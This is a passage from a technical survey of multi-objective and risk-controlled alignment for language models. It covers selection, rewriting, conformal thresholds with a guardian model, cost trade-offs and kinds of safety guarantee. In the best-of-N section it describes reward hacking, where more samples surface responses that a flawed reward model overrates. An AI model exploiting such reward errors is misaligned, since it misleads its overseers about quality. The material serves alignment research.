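Karmakar and colleagues' own system, Swiss-Knife, had a mismatch about this large. The typical spread of scores within a batch was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal entries in the preference vector, honesty would have had about 9% of the influence instead of a third.

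Swiss-Knife selects among candidates for each step of a response rather than among finished responses. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next step, and three adapters, one per objective, score them. The program normalises the scores, compares the candidates in pairs, and samples a winner, favouring those with high ratings. Switching normalisation off lowered honesty from 0.660 to 0.414 and quality from 0.792 to 0.596, but hardly changed safety. This matches the order expected from the spreads. But the same switch also removed the step that balances the pairwise ratings against the direct scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the mismatch between objectives.

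Normalising within the batch has its own weakness, because it can give a small difference in scores the same weight as a large one. Suppose two candidates have helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and harmlessness scores of 0.98 and 0.99. After normalisation, each candidate is one standard deviation above the mean on one objective and one below on the other. An equal preference vector therefore produces a tie, although the first candidate is far more helpful and almost exactly as harmless. Dividing by a spread measured once over many prompts would avoid this and keep the trade-off between objectives constant across prompts.

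Across seven preference vectors and 120 prompts, Swiss-Knife had a balanced score (the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty) of 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the unguided model and 0.742 for best-of-N with seven samples. The judge was a single language model from the same family as the generator. The preference vector had little effect. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 that two mixed vectors achieved, and the correlation between an objective's weight and its score was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Normalisation, even if necessary, was therefore not enough to make the outputs follow the preference vector.

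The pairwise comparisons also give less weight to scores with high estimated uncertainty. Randomly shuffling these estimates among the candidates made almost no difference, whereas setting them all to zero made the results slightly worse. The estimates therefore seem to work by softening every comparison, not by identifying which scores are unreliable. All this scoring slows Swiss-Knife to 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unguided model.

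### Good candidates that general reward models miss

Even perfectly scaled scores are of little use if the reward models measure the wrong qualities. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied this problem in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using personal writing tasks such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style. Qwen2.5-7B generated 64 responses to each prompt in nine datasets. The datasets include what the user actually wrote, so the researchers used ROUGE-L, a score based on shared word sequences, to measure how closely each response matched it.

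An ideal selector, which always picks the response with the highest ROUGE-L, kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64. The best of four general reward models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, captured at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers to questions, having more candidates never helped it. This is likely because the reward models learned to recognise qualities that most people like, which all 64 candidates already had, whereas the candidates differed in whose writing they resembled.

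The ideal selector's improvement is probably larger than what a user would notice. Among 64 responses, some will share more words with the user's text by luck. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score also scored highest on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, in only 12% to 37% of cases. Ma and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results.

The standard version of their own selector is a network with 2.8 million parameters. It takes as input the generator's final internal states for the prompt, the user's profile and the candidate response, rather than their text, and learns to predict the candidate's ROUGE-L score. It beat the four general reward models on every dataset, even on BLEU, which was not used in its training. An eight-billion-parameter reward model did better after fine-tuning on the same data, but a 30-million-parameter version of the selector achieved 45% to 94%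 of its gain. The smaller size matters because scoring a pool of candidates with an eight-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as generating them.

This method builds the profile from the user's history, so it doesn't have to ask the user questions, unlike the methods that fit coefficients to a user's comparisons. However, it needs access to the generator's internal states, so it can't be used with models available only through a commercial interface.

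### Rewriting a response

Selection can return only responses the model has already written. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by training a second language model to rewrite the first model's answer.

The training data are pairs of responses with a judgement for each objective. The rewriter is given the question, the worse response and a description of the objectives on which the other response is better, and learns to produce the better one. Before this stage, it is trained first to copy responses unchanged and then to turn a response into another of equal quality. At inference, a user lists the objectives in words, and the rewriter edits the first model's answer.

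When a seven-billion-parameter MetaAligner rewrote LLaMA2-Chat-7B's answers in assistant conversations, the rewritten answers beat the dataset's own 80.8% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. Retraining LLaMA2-Chat-7B instead gave win rates of 69.0% with MODPO and 63.8% with weighted-sum reinforcement learning. Training took 243 GPU hours for MetaAligner, 406 for MODPO and 1,892 for reinforcement learning, and the same MetaAligner also works for other models. However, the rewriter has to be large enough, since a 1.1-billion-parameter version lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness win rate by 3.8 percentage points, whereas the seven-billion-parameter version raised it by 19.2.

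MetaAligner needs only a new text description to handle a new objective. The seven-billion-parameter version improved the win rate for specificity by about 25 points without having been trained on that objective, although adding fairness to the list made answers less readable and less factual. MetaAligner doesn't accept a preference vector. The prompt lists the objectives but not how much each one counts, so a user can't ask for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. Every answer also requires a second full generation by a trained network.

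### Fitting a threshold to a risk budget

Best-of-N and rewriting can raise average scores, but neither gives an operator a limit on how often bad answers reach users. Conformal risk control, a statistical method published in 2024, provides such a limit by fitting one number to labelled examples. Overman and Bayati use it to decide when to switch from a more helpful or cheaper model to a cautious one.

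The method needs a threshold *t* that makes the system more cautious as it rises. It also needs a loss for each labelled example *i*, written Lᵢ(t), such as 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum *B*, and raising the threshold must never increase it. With *n* examples in the calibration set and a risk budget α, the fitted threshold is

$$\hat t=\inf\Big\{t:\;\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(t)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\},\qquad \hat R_n(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(t).$$

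In words, the program finds the lowest threshold at which the average calibration loss is slightly below the budget. With 400 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a budget of 0.10, the average may be at most

$$\frac{0.10\times 401-1}{400}=0.09775.$$

If every loss is 0 or 1, this allows at most 39 failures among the 400 examples, rather than 40, because the second term in the rule adds the maximum loss for the next, unseen example. With that addition, 39 failures become 40 out of 401, which is just under 10%, while 40 failures become 41 out of 401, which is just over.

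The rule guarantees that the expected loss on a new example is at most α. If we could also see the new example's losses, we could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 examples is at most α. The rule instead assumes that the new example has the largest possible loss, so its threshold is at least as high. Raising the threshold can't increase the loss, so the rule's expected loss is no greater than it would be at the threshold chosen with all the losses visible. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new example's expected loss at that threshold equals the expected average over all *n* + 1, which is at most α.

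This argument holds regardless of how the models work or how good their scores are. Poor scores raise the threshold and make the system more cautious, but the guarantee still holds. With a budget of 0.10 and a maximum loss of 1, the rule needs at least nine calibration examples, and with exactly nine, a threshold qualifies only if it gives zero loss on all of them. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from one particular set can have an expected loss above the budget.

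### A primary model and a guardian

Overman and Bayati's method, Conformal Arbitrage, applies this rule to a list of options. A primary model pursues the main objective, such as helpfulness or low cost. A guardian, which can be a second model or a person, protects the guardrail metric. For each prompt:

1. The primary model scores every option.
2. The program keeps the options whose scores are within *t* of the best one.
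3. If only one option remains, the program returns it.
4. If more than one remains, the guardian scores those options and the program returns its favourite.

The loss is the guardian's highest score among all the options minus its highest score among the options kept. Keeping more options never increases this loss, as the calibration rule requires. In the three-response example, helpfulness can be the primary score and harmlessness the guardian's score.

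| Threshold | Options kept | Response returned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 1 |
| 0.3 | A and C | C | 0.3 |
| 1 | A, B and C | B | 0 |

At the middle threshold, the method returns the careful compromise, because the primary model removes the useless option before the guardian chooses. Switching between the two models at random would return only A or B. A developer fits a single threshold *t* on many prompts, so it will return the compromise for some of them and an extreme for others.

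Overman and Bayati also state a theorem that the fitted threshold is nearly optimal among rules of this form. Compared with the ideal threshold, its expected loss of utility on the main objective shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. In the printed proof, however, they treat a bound that holds on average over calibration sets as if it held for each one. Without further assumptions about how smoothly the utility changes, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*n*. With a few hundred examples, the shortfall could matter more than the theorem suggests.

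### Saving money on factual questions

The first experiment examined the trade-off between cost and accuracy on a 684-question version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has four options. GPT-4.1 nano was the primary model and the larger GPT-4.1 was the guardian. Both models output a confidence for every option. The calibration loss was 1 if GPT-4.1 would have answered correctly but the program had already removed the correct option, and 0 otherwise. Overman and Bayati fitted the threshold on 400 questions, tested it on the other 284, and repeated this for 30 random splits.

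| Risk budget | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions passed to the guardian | Accuracy compared with random routing at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 0.559 | $0.03 | 0% | – |
| 0.25 | 0.621 | $0.19 | 28% | −0.011 |
| 0.20 | 0.672 | $0.23 | 34% | +0.019 |
| 0.15 | 0.714 | $0.30 | 45% | +0.029 |
| 0.10 | 0.766 | $0.41 | 62% | +0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.806 | $0.52 | 79% | +0.016 |
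| Guardian alone | 0.833 | $0.62 | 100% | – |

With a budget of 0.10, accuracy was 6.7 percentage points below the guardian's, within the ten points allowed. The drop was probably about three points smaller than the limit because the combined system answered some questions correctly that GPT-4.1 would have got wrong, and the loss does not count these.

The last column compares Conformal Arbitrage with a router that sends a fixed share of questions to the guardian at random, which is a more demanding test than the guarantee. Conformal Arbitrage beat the random router by about three points at most, and did slightly worse at a budget of 0.25. At that budget, the threshold is so low that the program often removes the correct option before the guardian sees the question. When the researchers let the guardian choose from all four options instead, accuracy rose from 0.621 to 0.687 and the cost rose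 by about 10%. So the filtering that found a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness in the earlier example lowers accuracy when a question has one correct option.

The gain over random routing was smaller on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. It peaked at 1.8 points and was slightly negative at the loosest and tightest budgets. With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini as the primary model and a budget of 0.025, the system matched the guardian's accuracy on TruthfulQA at about 61% of the guardian's cost.

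### Balancing helpfulness and safety

The experiment closest to alignment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared two responses to each prompt for helpfulness and for safety, and rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 pairs in which the severity ratings differed and the more helpful response was not the safer one. The primary model was GPT-4.1, which was told to score helpfulness and ignore safety. The guardian was a rule that picked the response with the lower severity rating. Each of the 30 trials used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing.

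| Risk budget | Chose the response annotators found more helpful | Average excess severity | Pairs passed to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 47.5% | 0.571 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 36% |
| 0.40 | 39.3% | 0.379 | 52% |
| 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 72% |
| 0.20 | 27.0% | 0.161 | 82% |
| 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0.000 | 100% |

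Every average is within its budget. At the same level of excess severity, the method agreed with the annotators on helpfulness 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing did. This improvement is real but small, and it is limited by the primary model, GPT-4.1, which on its own agreed with the annotators on 51.9% of these pairs, barely above chance. Knowing when to trust the primary model would help more if that model judged helpfulness better.

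The guardian's score of 15.6% is odd. If the more helpful response is never the safer one, a guardian that always picks the safer one should score zero. Presumably the annotators' choice of the safer response sometimes conflicts with their severity ratings. If so, the labels that define safety in this experiment are inconsistent for about one pair in six.

The calibration rule as printed also assumes a maximum loss of 1, but a difference in severity can reach 3. With 500 examples and a budget of 0.10, using a maximum of 3 would lower the permitted calibration average from 0.0982 to 0.0942. This is unlikely to change the results much, but an operator with a small calibration set should use the right maximum.

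Some limits come from the design. Both experiments choose from a fixed list of options, which suits exam questions better than conversation, and open-ended text raises further problems for the guarantee. The method also measures loss relative to the guardian. When both responses to a prompt are dangerous, picking the less dangerous one counts as no loss, so a budget of 0.10 doesn't cap the severity of what users see. On TruthfulQA, the guardian was wrong on about 17% of questions, none of which counted against the budget.

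The safety guardian is the least realistic part because it used severity ratings that annotators had already assigned, which no live system would have for new responses. A human reviewer could replace it, but would have to judge 72% of the pairs at a budget of 0.30. A safety classifier would be cheaper, and the guarantee would still hold mathematically, but the budget would limit harm as measured by the classifier.

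### Checking a property across many inputs

Some requirements concern how a model's answers to different inputs relate to each other, so no single response can violate them. For example, a model that predicts cancer survival should not give a later-stage patient better odds than an otherwise identical patient at an earlier stage. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) applied the same calibration rule to such requirements.

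Their method puts a band around each prediction of a fixed model, from f(x) − t⁻ to f(x) + t⁺, and fits the two widths. The loss comes from a random test. To check that predictions fall as some feature rises, the test takes an example, changes that feature to another value, and compares the two bands. The test fails if the band at the higher value lies entirely above the band at the lower one, because no falling prediction could then fit inside both. Wider bands fail less often, so the loss decreases as the bands widen, as the rule requires.

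In an experiment on power plant output with 9,568 records, the unmodified model failed 75% of these tests. Calibration brought the failure rate down to the budget each time:

| Risk budget | Failure rate | Mean squared error of adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.75 | 10.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 10.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 11.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 14.46 |
| Model retrained to satisfy the property | 0.00 | 16.21 |

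Here two fitted numbers gave most of the desired behaviour with a smaller loss of accuracy than retraining, although Overman and colleagues call this fortuitous. The guarantee is only that the band probably contains some function that nearly has the property, and a user still has to pick predictions from within the band. The experiments used tables of numbers. A language model's answers have no obvious upper and lower edge, so it is unclear what would correspond to a band.

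### Limiting the worst cases

Average harm can stay below a limit even when a few responses are seriously harmful. Suppose 95 of 100 responses have a harm rating of 0 and the other five have a rating of 1. The average is 0.05, which may look acceptable, and even the 90th percentile is 0, but the average over the worst tenth is 0.5. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) fits a threshold that limits such tail averages, known in finance as conditional value at risk.

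Like best-of-N, the method starts from a pool of sampled responses. An automatic scorer, such as a toxicity classifier, rates each one, and the program keeps those that score below the threshold. If none qualifies, the system declines to answer, which counts as no harm. For the calibration set, human raters judge every response, and the loss for a prompt is the worst rating they gave to any response kept. Raising the threshold can only add responses, so it never lowers the loss. The program picks the highest threshold that is still safe.

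For each threshold, the program computes the tail average over the calibration prompts and adds a margin for sampling error, about 1.64 standard errors for 95% confidence. It then picks the highest threshold such that this sum stays within the budget at that threshold and at every lower one. The resulting guarantee holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, whereas Conformal Arbitrage's holds on average over all of them.

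Because the loss uses the worst response kept, the operator can return any kept response and remain within the limit. The selection methods above can therefore be applied after the threshold has removed the responses that are too risky, with a program returning the most helpful of the rest or the one that best suits the user. The drawback is the amount of labelling, since 400 prompts with 16 responses each require at least 6,400 human ratings.

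The guarantee holds no matter how much the automatic scorer disagrees with people. A bad scorer leads to a lower threshold and more refusals. Refusing everything would meet any budget, so an operator also has to monitor the refusal rate.

Chen and colleagues promise a finite-sample guarantee in their introduction, but their main theorem holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. They also describe more conservative margins that are valid for any number of prompts, but these can be too wide to use for rare harms. With 400 prompts, 95% confidence and ratings between 0 and 1, the margin based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives an upper bound of at least 0.68 on the average of the worst tenth, even if no response kept in the calibration set was harmful at all. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would take more than 18,000 prompts.

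## What can be changed later, and at what cost

Fitting a threshold for rare harms can take thousands of labelled prompts, but an operator who has those labels can later change the risk budget without training anything. It is harder to change the preference vector, add an objective, replace the base model, or serve many users who want different trade-offs at once. Few methods can do all of this and also work through an interface that returns text but hides the weights and next-token probabilities, which is the only access some operators have.

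| Method family | Change the preference vector | Add an objective | Replace the base model | Serve many trade-offs at once | Work through a text-only interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run per vector | Train again | Train again | Train again | One stored model per vector | No |
| One conditioned model | Edit the input | Usually train again | Train again | One model for everyone | No, since training needs the weights |
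| Merged experts | Average again | Train one expert | Train every expert again | One merged model per vector, or adapters mixed per request | No |
| Combined decoding | Change the coefficients | Train one expert | Train every expert again | Every expert runs for every user | No, needs next-token probabilities |
| Small networks guiding a frozen model | Change the coefficients | Train another guide, or retrain a shared one | Often keep the guides, if the tokenizer is the same | The base model and all guides run for every user | No, needs next-token probabilities |
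| Selection among finished responses | Rank again | Add a reward model | Keep the reward models, refit any multiplier | Several responses per user | Yes |
| Threshold between two models | Refit, but only along one line | Define a new loss and label examples for it | Refit | One or two calls per query | Yes |

The threshold method works with a text-only interface because the models can write their scores as text, as they did in Overman and Bayati's experiment on factual questions. When the program could not read the primary model's reply, it gave all the options equal scores, so every option stayed in and the guardian decided. Overman and Bayati contrast their method with Cascaded Selective Evaluation, an earlier method for escalating from one model to another, which prompts each model many times and needs its token probabilities.

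A reward model is easier to reuse with a new base model than an expert is, but it may not suit the new model equally well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a language model is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The paper also proves that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Best-of-N with a single reward model avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

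### Three objectives and a hundred preference vectors

The table shows the work each approach requires if an operator has three objectives and wants to offer 100 preference vectors. The GPU hours are based on the about 9.3 hours per run that Lee and colleagues measured on a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained with two objectives, so the figures for three are rough estimates.

| Approach | Training runs | GPU hours | Models to store | Work for each answer |
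|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run per vector | 100 | 927 | 100 | One model pass per token |
| One conditioned model | 1 | 9 | 1 | One model pass per token |
| Merged experts | 3 | 28 | 3 experts, plus one merged model for each vector in use | One model pass per token |
| Combined decoding | 3 | 28 | 3 experts | Three model passes per token |
| Threshold | None, if two suitable models exist | None | 2, or none if a provider hosts them | One or two model calls per query |

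The threshold also needs a few hundred labelled examples per setting. An operator can reuse them for several risk budgets if the models, the prompts and the definition of harm stay the same. The threshold can't fully replace the other approaches, because it only allows trade-offs along a single line between two models, while a hundred preference vectors over three objectives cover a triangle of possible trade-offs.

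Combined decoding uses less compute for training than 100 separate models but more for each response. If we assume for illustration that one model takes one GPU-second to write a response, combined decoding takes two extra GPU-seconds. Its total compute would then stay below that of the separate models until it had written about 1.6 million responses. The conditioned model uses less total compute than either at any volume, provided that its answers are good enough and nobody adds a fourth objective.

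These counts also depend on whether they include training the experts. Shi and colleagues call combined decoding "training-free", and Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, count zero trained models for both combined decoding and merging. Both descriptions assume that a suitable expert for each objective already exists. That may be realistic for helpfulness, but an operator whose third objective is following the company's own style guide will have to train that expert.

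### Memory

A model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three experts take 42 gigabytes and a hundred models take 1.4 terabytes. Storage is cheap, but a model has to be in a GPU's memory to respond quickly, and requests for different models cannot share a batch.

Adapters reduce this cost considerably. Li and colleagues turn each expert's difference from the base model into a low-rank adapter, without further training. They found that rank 128 was enough for assistant tasks, while mathematics suffered noticeably below that rank. On a Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters, an adapter of rank 128 on every large matrix has about 320 million parameters, or 0.64 gigabytes. With the base matrix written as W and the adapter for objective *i* as BᵢAᵢ, each layer computes

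$$Wh+\sum_i w_i\,B_iA_i h,$$

where *h* is the layer's input. This is exactly what a merged model would compute, but the preference vector can differ from one request to the next in the same batch. The three adapters add about 14% to the arithmetic, and the operator never has to store a merged model. The count of one merged model per vector is therefore avoidable.

Their full method, HoE, adds more adapters for intermediate trade-offs and small routers that set how much of each adapter to use in each layer. With five objectives weighted equally, HoE's average score was 62.1, compared with 60.0 for combined decoding and 58.2 for rewarded soups. HoE needs only one pass through the base model per token. Li and colleagues count zero trained models for HoE as well, although they train the routers by reinforcement learning. The routers are tiny, but training them still requires reward models and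 sampled responses.

Running several models also multiplies the memory each conversation needs. A Llama-2 model of this size keeps about half a megabyte of intermediate results per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes about half a gigabyte with one model and 1.5 gigabytes with three experts.

### Time and money per answer

If each expert has its own GPU, the three passes for each token can run at the same time. The user then waits only for the slowest pass, but the operator still pays for all three GPUs.

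*PARM* (2025) defines an autoregressive reward model's score for a response as the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens, so a single pass scores every possible next token. With three objectives, GenARM makes four passes per token, one for the base model and one for each objective. PARM makes two because, as *UniARM* (2026) describes, it mixes the objectives inside one reward model's parameters. *GenARM* (2024) reports that its method was more efficient than earlier reward-guided methods when generating 128 tokens on one GPU, with a base model and a reward model of seven billion parameters each. Methods that score each candidate separately are likely to be slower. Swiss-Knife, for example, ran at less than a tenth of the unguided model's speed.

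The threshold method makes one or two model calls per question, and its published costs are close to what those calls should cost. At a risk budget of 0.05 on the factual questions, it averaged 1.79 calls per question, using the larger model on 78.9% of them. The expected cost is therefore 0.032 + 0.789 × 0.620 = $0.521 per 1,000 questions, exactly what Overman and Bayati measured. At a budget of 0.25, the same calculation gives $0.204, but they measured $0.188, perhaps because the guardian then had fewer options to read and score. Running both models on 400 questions for calibration costs about 26 cents, and using 300 or 500 examples instead changed accuracy by only a point or two. These prices are from May 2025 and leave out the cost of labelling.

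The waiting time for best-of-N is harder to estimate, because it depends on what else the server is doing. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes the two extremes. If the server has spare capacity, it generates all N responses in parallel, and the user waits for the longest one. If the server is full, it generates them one at a time, and the wait approaches the sum of their generation times. In the paper's simulation, 40 responses take as long as one in the first case, 40 times as long in the second, and about 1.5 times as long halfway between.

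They propose to draw a first batch, note how long it took, and draw a second batch only if the likely improvement is worth the wait. To make scores comparable across prompts, they replace the best score so far with *u*, the share of the model's possible responses to that prompt that it beats. A second batch of *N* responses then raises *u* on average by

$$\frac{N}{N+1}-u+\frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

If the best response so far beats 90% of the alternatives, a second batch of 20 responses should raise that share by about 0.058. With one pair of penalties from the paper, 0.0003 per response and 0.032 per second, the second batch is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 1.6 seconds. That time isn't known in advance, so the program predicts it from the first batch.

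The rule was tested on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt dataset. The table shows how much it saves in combined cost (responses plus waiting time) compared with an ordinary best-of-40 of the same quality.

| How much of the latency grows with batch size | Price of one second, in responses | Saving when the rule ignores measured latency | Saving when the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
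| Does not apply | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| None | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| None | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Half | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| All | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| All | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to lie between the extremes. The saving there was only 2.6%, and even that figure assumes favourable conditions. They generated the latencies from a formula instead of measuring a live server, made them vary widely, and made the first batch's time as good a predictor of the second's as their model allows. Best-of-40 probably still requires a lot of computation on a busy server, with or without the adaptive rule.

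### Responses the base model almost never writes

More samples help only if the base model sometimes writes a good response. If it does so with probability *p*, getting the first one takes 1/*p* samples on average, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 3/*p*. The base model writes response C in the running example 20% of the time, so it takes 5 samples on average and 14 for a 95% chance. A response that it writes once in a million times takes one million on average and about three million for a 95% chance. The operator has to repeat this sampling for every prompt.

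Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, extend this simple count to imperfect reward models. They measure how well the base model covers a better policy π\* by

$$\mathcal{C}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A policy that always returns one response has a coefficient of 1/*p*, so the coefficient is 5 for a policy that always returns C. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If ε is the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the base model's responses, every alignment algorithm provably falls short of π\* by at least ¼√(𝒞ε²) in some cases, however much computing it uses.

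This happens because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model that is wrong by 0.5 on a response with a probability of 1%, and perfect everywhere else, has a typical error of 0.05. An algorithm may then pick a bad response if it relies on the score, or miss a good one if it discounts the score. The bound in this case is 0.125.

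Another weakness of best-of-N is that drawing more samples also finds more of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the base model writes a worthless response D once in every thousand samples, and the reward models wrongly give it a combined score of 1, while C scores 0.7 and A and B score 0.5. With 16 samples, the program returns C about 96% of the time and D about 2%. With 1,000 samples it returns D 63% of the time, and with 5,000 it returns D almost always. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with N and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

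Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response a weight that grows in a straight line with its score:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here r̂ is the imperfect score, and the program sets λ so that the probabilities sum to one. (This λ is not a multiplier for a constraint.) The program estimates λ from one set of samples, then draws a second set and accepts each response in it with probability proportional to its weight. When β is 0.01 in the example with D, the program returns C about 97% of the time and D about 3%, however many samples it draws beyond the number needed for a good approximation. With the exponential weights of the KL penalty, it returns C at most about 65% of the time at any β, because weights steep enough to make A and B rare also make D more likely.

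Huang and colleagues prove that their method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor if the operator chooses β well. The best β depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, and an operator knows neither exactly. With this method, drawing too many samples can no longer ruin the result. The method uses only sampled responses and their scores, so it also works through a text-only interface.

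### What training can add

Training can make a rare response common, but reinforcement learning starts from the same samples as best-of-N. In the simplest model, with one adjustable logit per response, the gradient of the average reward for response *y* is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big),$$

where r̄ is the current average reward. A response with a probability of one in a million gets a gradient of about a millionth, even with a perfect score. Razin and colleagues' result leads to the same conclusion, since a good response that rare adds almost nothing to the variance of the scores.

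Imitation can teach a format, a fact or a way of declining that the base model would hardly ever produce. If a person writes the response and the developer trains the model to reproduce it, the gradient for its logit is 1 − π(*y* | *x*), which is largest when the response is least likely. Reinforcement learning can also teach such responses in stages, by first strengthening partial successes that the model does write, because real networks share parameters between responses.

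Under the KL penalty, training and selection can target the same distribution but need very different amounts of computation. Suppose β is 0.1, a one-in-a-million response scores 1, and every other response scores 0. An optimally trained model would give the rare response about once in 46 answers, while a program that selects from the unchanged base model needs about a million samples to find it once. Training does this search in advance, or avoids it by using demonstrations, whereas selection repeats it for every prompt.

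Guided decoding falls between the two. A guide can raise the probability of each token in turn, so it may produce a response that the base model would almost never write on its own. But MAVIS and CAGE can choose only from the most likely next tokens, and if the base model lacks a fact, the guide has to supply it. These limits may matter little for ordinary preferences. When GPT-4 compared the answers, GenARM did slightly better than a model trained with DPO.

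### Who can leave the adjustment out

A guide, a multiplier or a threshold works only while someone applies it. On a hosted service, the provider controls the system, and a user who sees only the final answers cannot switch off the selection step. The provider can also tighten a threshold for every user within minutes. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the reward model or the guardian and get the base model's behaviour.

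Trained behaviour is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. A company that releases a model for others to run therefore has a strong reason to build its minimum standard of safety into the weights, even if it uses an outside layer on its own servers. After release, the company cannot recall downloaded copies to correct mistakes.

Later fine-tuning may weaken trained behaviour too, even when nobody intends it. Training on helpfulness data alone changes the same weights that earlier safety training changed, a problem Lin and colleagues designed OrthAlign to reduce. Their method protects the safety directions only during fine-tuning that uses it. Someone else who fine-tunes the released model need not use it, so it makes sense to evaluate safety again after each round of fine-tuning.

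An adapter that ships as a separate file is as easy to leave out as a threshold, but one merged into the base weights is harder to remove unless the original base model is also public. Anyone who runs a conditioned model can set its preference vector, so once the weights are public, no operator can block a vector that gives harmlessness no weight. A developer who wants a fixed minimum for harmlessness in a released model would have to leave such vectors out of training, then test what the model does when someone enters them anyway.

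## What the guarantees promise and what they assume

Testing covers only the prompts that a developer tries, so many alignment papers also offer guarantees. They use the word "guarantee" for at least five different claims. The table gives a formula for each claim and a case in which the claim is true but a user is still harmed. The last two rows are versions of the same claim, that a limit holds more reliably than it would if it applied only to the average.

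In the formulas, J is the regularised objective, g is a harmlessness model's score, and b is the required average of g. L is a loss that developers measure on labelled examples, and t̂ is the fitted threshold. R is one finished system's average loss over all future prompts, and C is the total safety cost of one response.

| Claim | Formula | How a user can still come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training converges | πₜ → π* as training continues | The reward model gives its highest score to a confident answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, and training settles on that answer |
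| The result is optimal for the stated rewards | J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every model π | With an equal preference vector and β at 0.1, the optimal model in the three-response example still writes the harmful response A 18% of the time |
| A constraint holds on average under the reward models | E[g(x, y)] ≥ b | Average harmlessness is exactly the required 0.5, and the model writes A 29% of the time |
| A measured loss stays within budget on average over calibration sets and new prompts | E[L(t̂)] ≤ α | Every answer about doses is dangerous, but these are 5% of answers and the budget is 10% |
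| A limit holds with high probability | Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ | The same system passes, because R is also an average over prompts |
| A limit holds for each prompt | Pr(C(x, y) ≤ d) = 1 for every x | The cost function detects threats but gives a wrong dose a cost of zero |

The guarantees about convergence, optimality and constraints under reward models all concern scores that networks produce. A guarantee about a measured loss can instead concern harm that people have labelled, so it can rest on evidence from outside the system.

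### Certifying a retrained model

Overman and Bayati object that weight-based methods don't guarantee a limit on the guardrail metric. This is true of the methods they cite, but not of changing weights in general, because a developer can train a model in any way and then test it on prompts not used in training.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into their method, HC-RLHF:

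1. The developer reserves some prompts for a safety test and trains on the rest.
2. Training maximises reward under a deliberately strict limit: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. This makes the model more likely to pass the test.
3. The trained model answers the *m* reserved prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The program computes an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

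The upper bound is

$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where c̄ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs, δ is the permitted chance of error, and *t* is a quantile of Student's t distribution. Suppose that the costs have a standard deviation of 5 and δ is 0.1. With 4,000 reserved prompts, the measured average has to be about 0.10 below the limit. With 100 prompts, it has to be about 0.65 below.

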